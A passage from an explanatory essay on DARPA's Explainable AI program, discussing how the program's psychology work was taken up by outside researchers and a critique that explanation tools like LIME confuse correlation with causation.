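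Even complete records could not show what the teams would have built without the psychologists, because DARPA gave all eleven teams access to the same advice at the same time. If it had arranged regular meetings with a psychologist for only some teams, comparing them with the rest would have given some evidence of the psychologists' influence, though eleven teams is a small sample and their projects varied widely.

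### Use outside the program

The psychologists' work has had a clearer influence on outside researchers, who have used the satisfaction scale, tested the trust scale and adapted the Data/Frame model. DARPA helped make this possible by collecting the program's code, papers and reports in a public toolkit.

These cases don't prove that outsiders valued the psychology more than the technical teams did. Far more researchers work outside the program than ever worked in it, and they have had several more years to use the results. Their needs also differed, since an experimenter can copy eight statements into a survey in an afternoon, while an engineer who accepts that explaining is exploration still has to invent an interface for it. The survey statements, though the easiest product to adopt, may be the least useful for DARPA's purpose.

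The wider field still doesn't seem to have absorbed basic ideas from the study of explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the field "is confused about the nature of scientific explanation" and presents patterns as if they were causes. One of its examples is LIME, a popular tool that explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the system's behavior on similar inputs. It says such tools mix up different kinds of relationship and can even highlight variables that have no statistical connection with the predicted outcome.

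Philosophers and psychologists had distinguished patterns from causes long before DARPA's program, and both Miller and the psychology team had presented the distinction to AI researchers by 2019. Charles River's team applied it by running experiments on its agents instead of relying on correlations. But the criticism that tools such as LIME find patterns rather than causes does not apply to every use of them. LIME may show what a model depends on without showing anything about the world, and that can be enough for a user who only wants to know whether the model is relying on the wrong thing.
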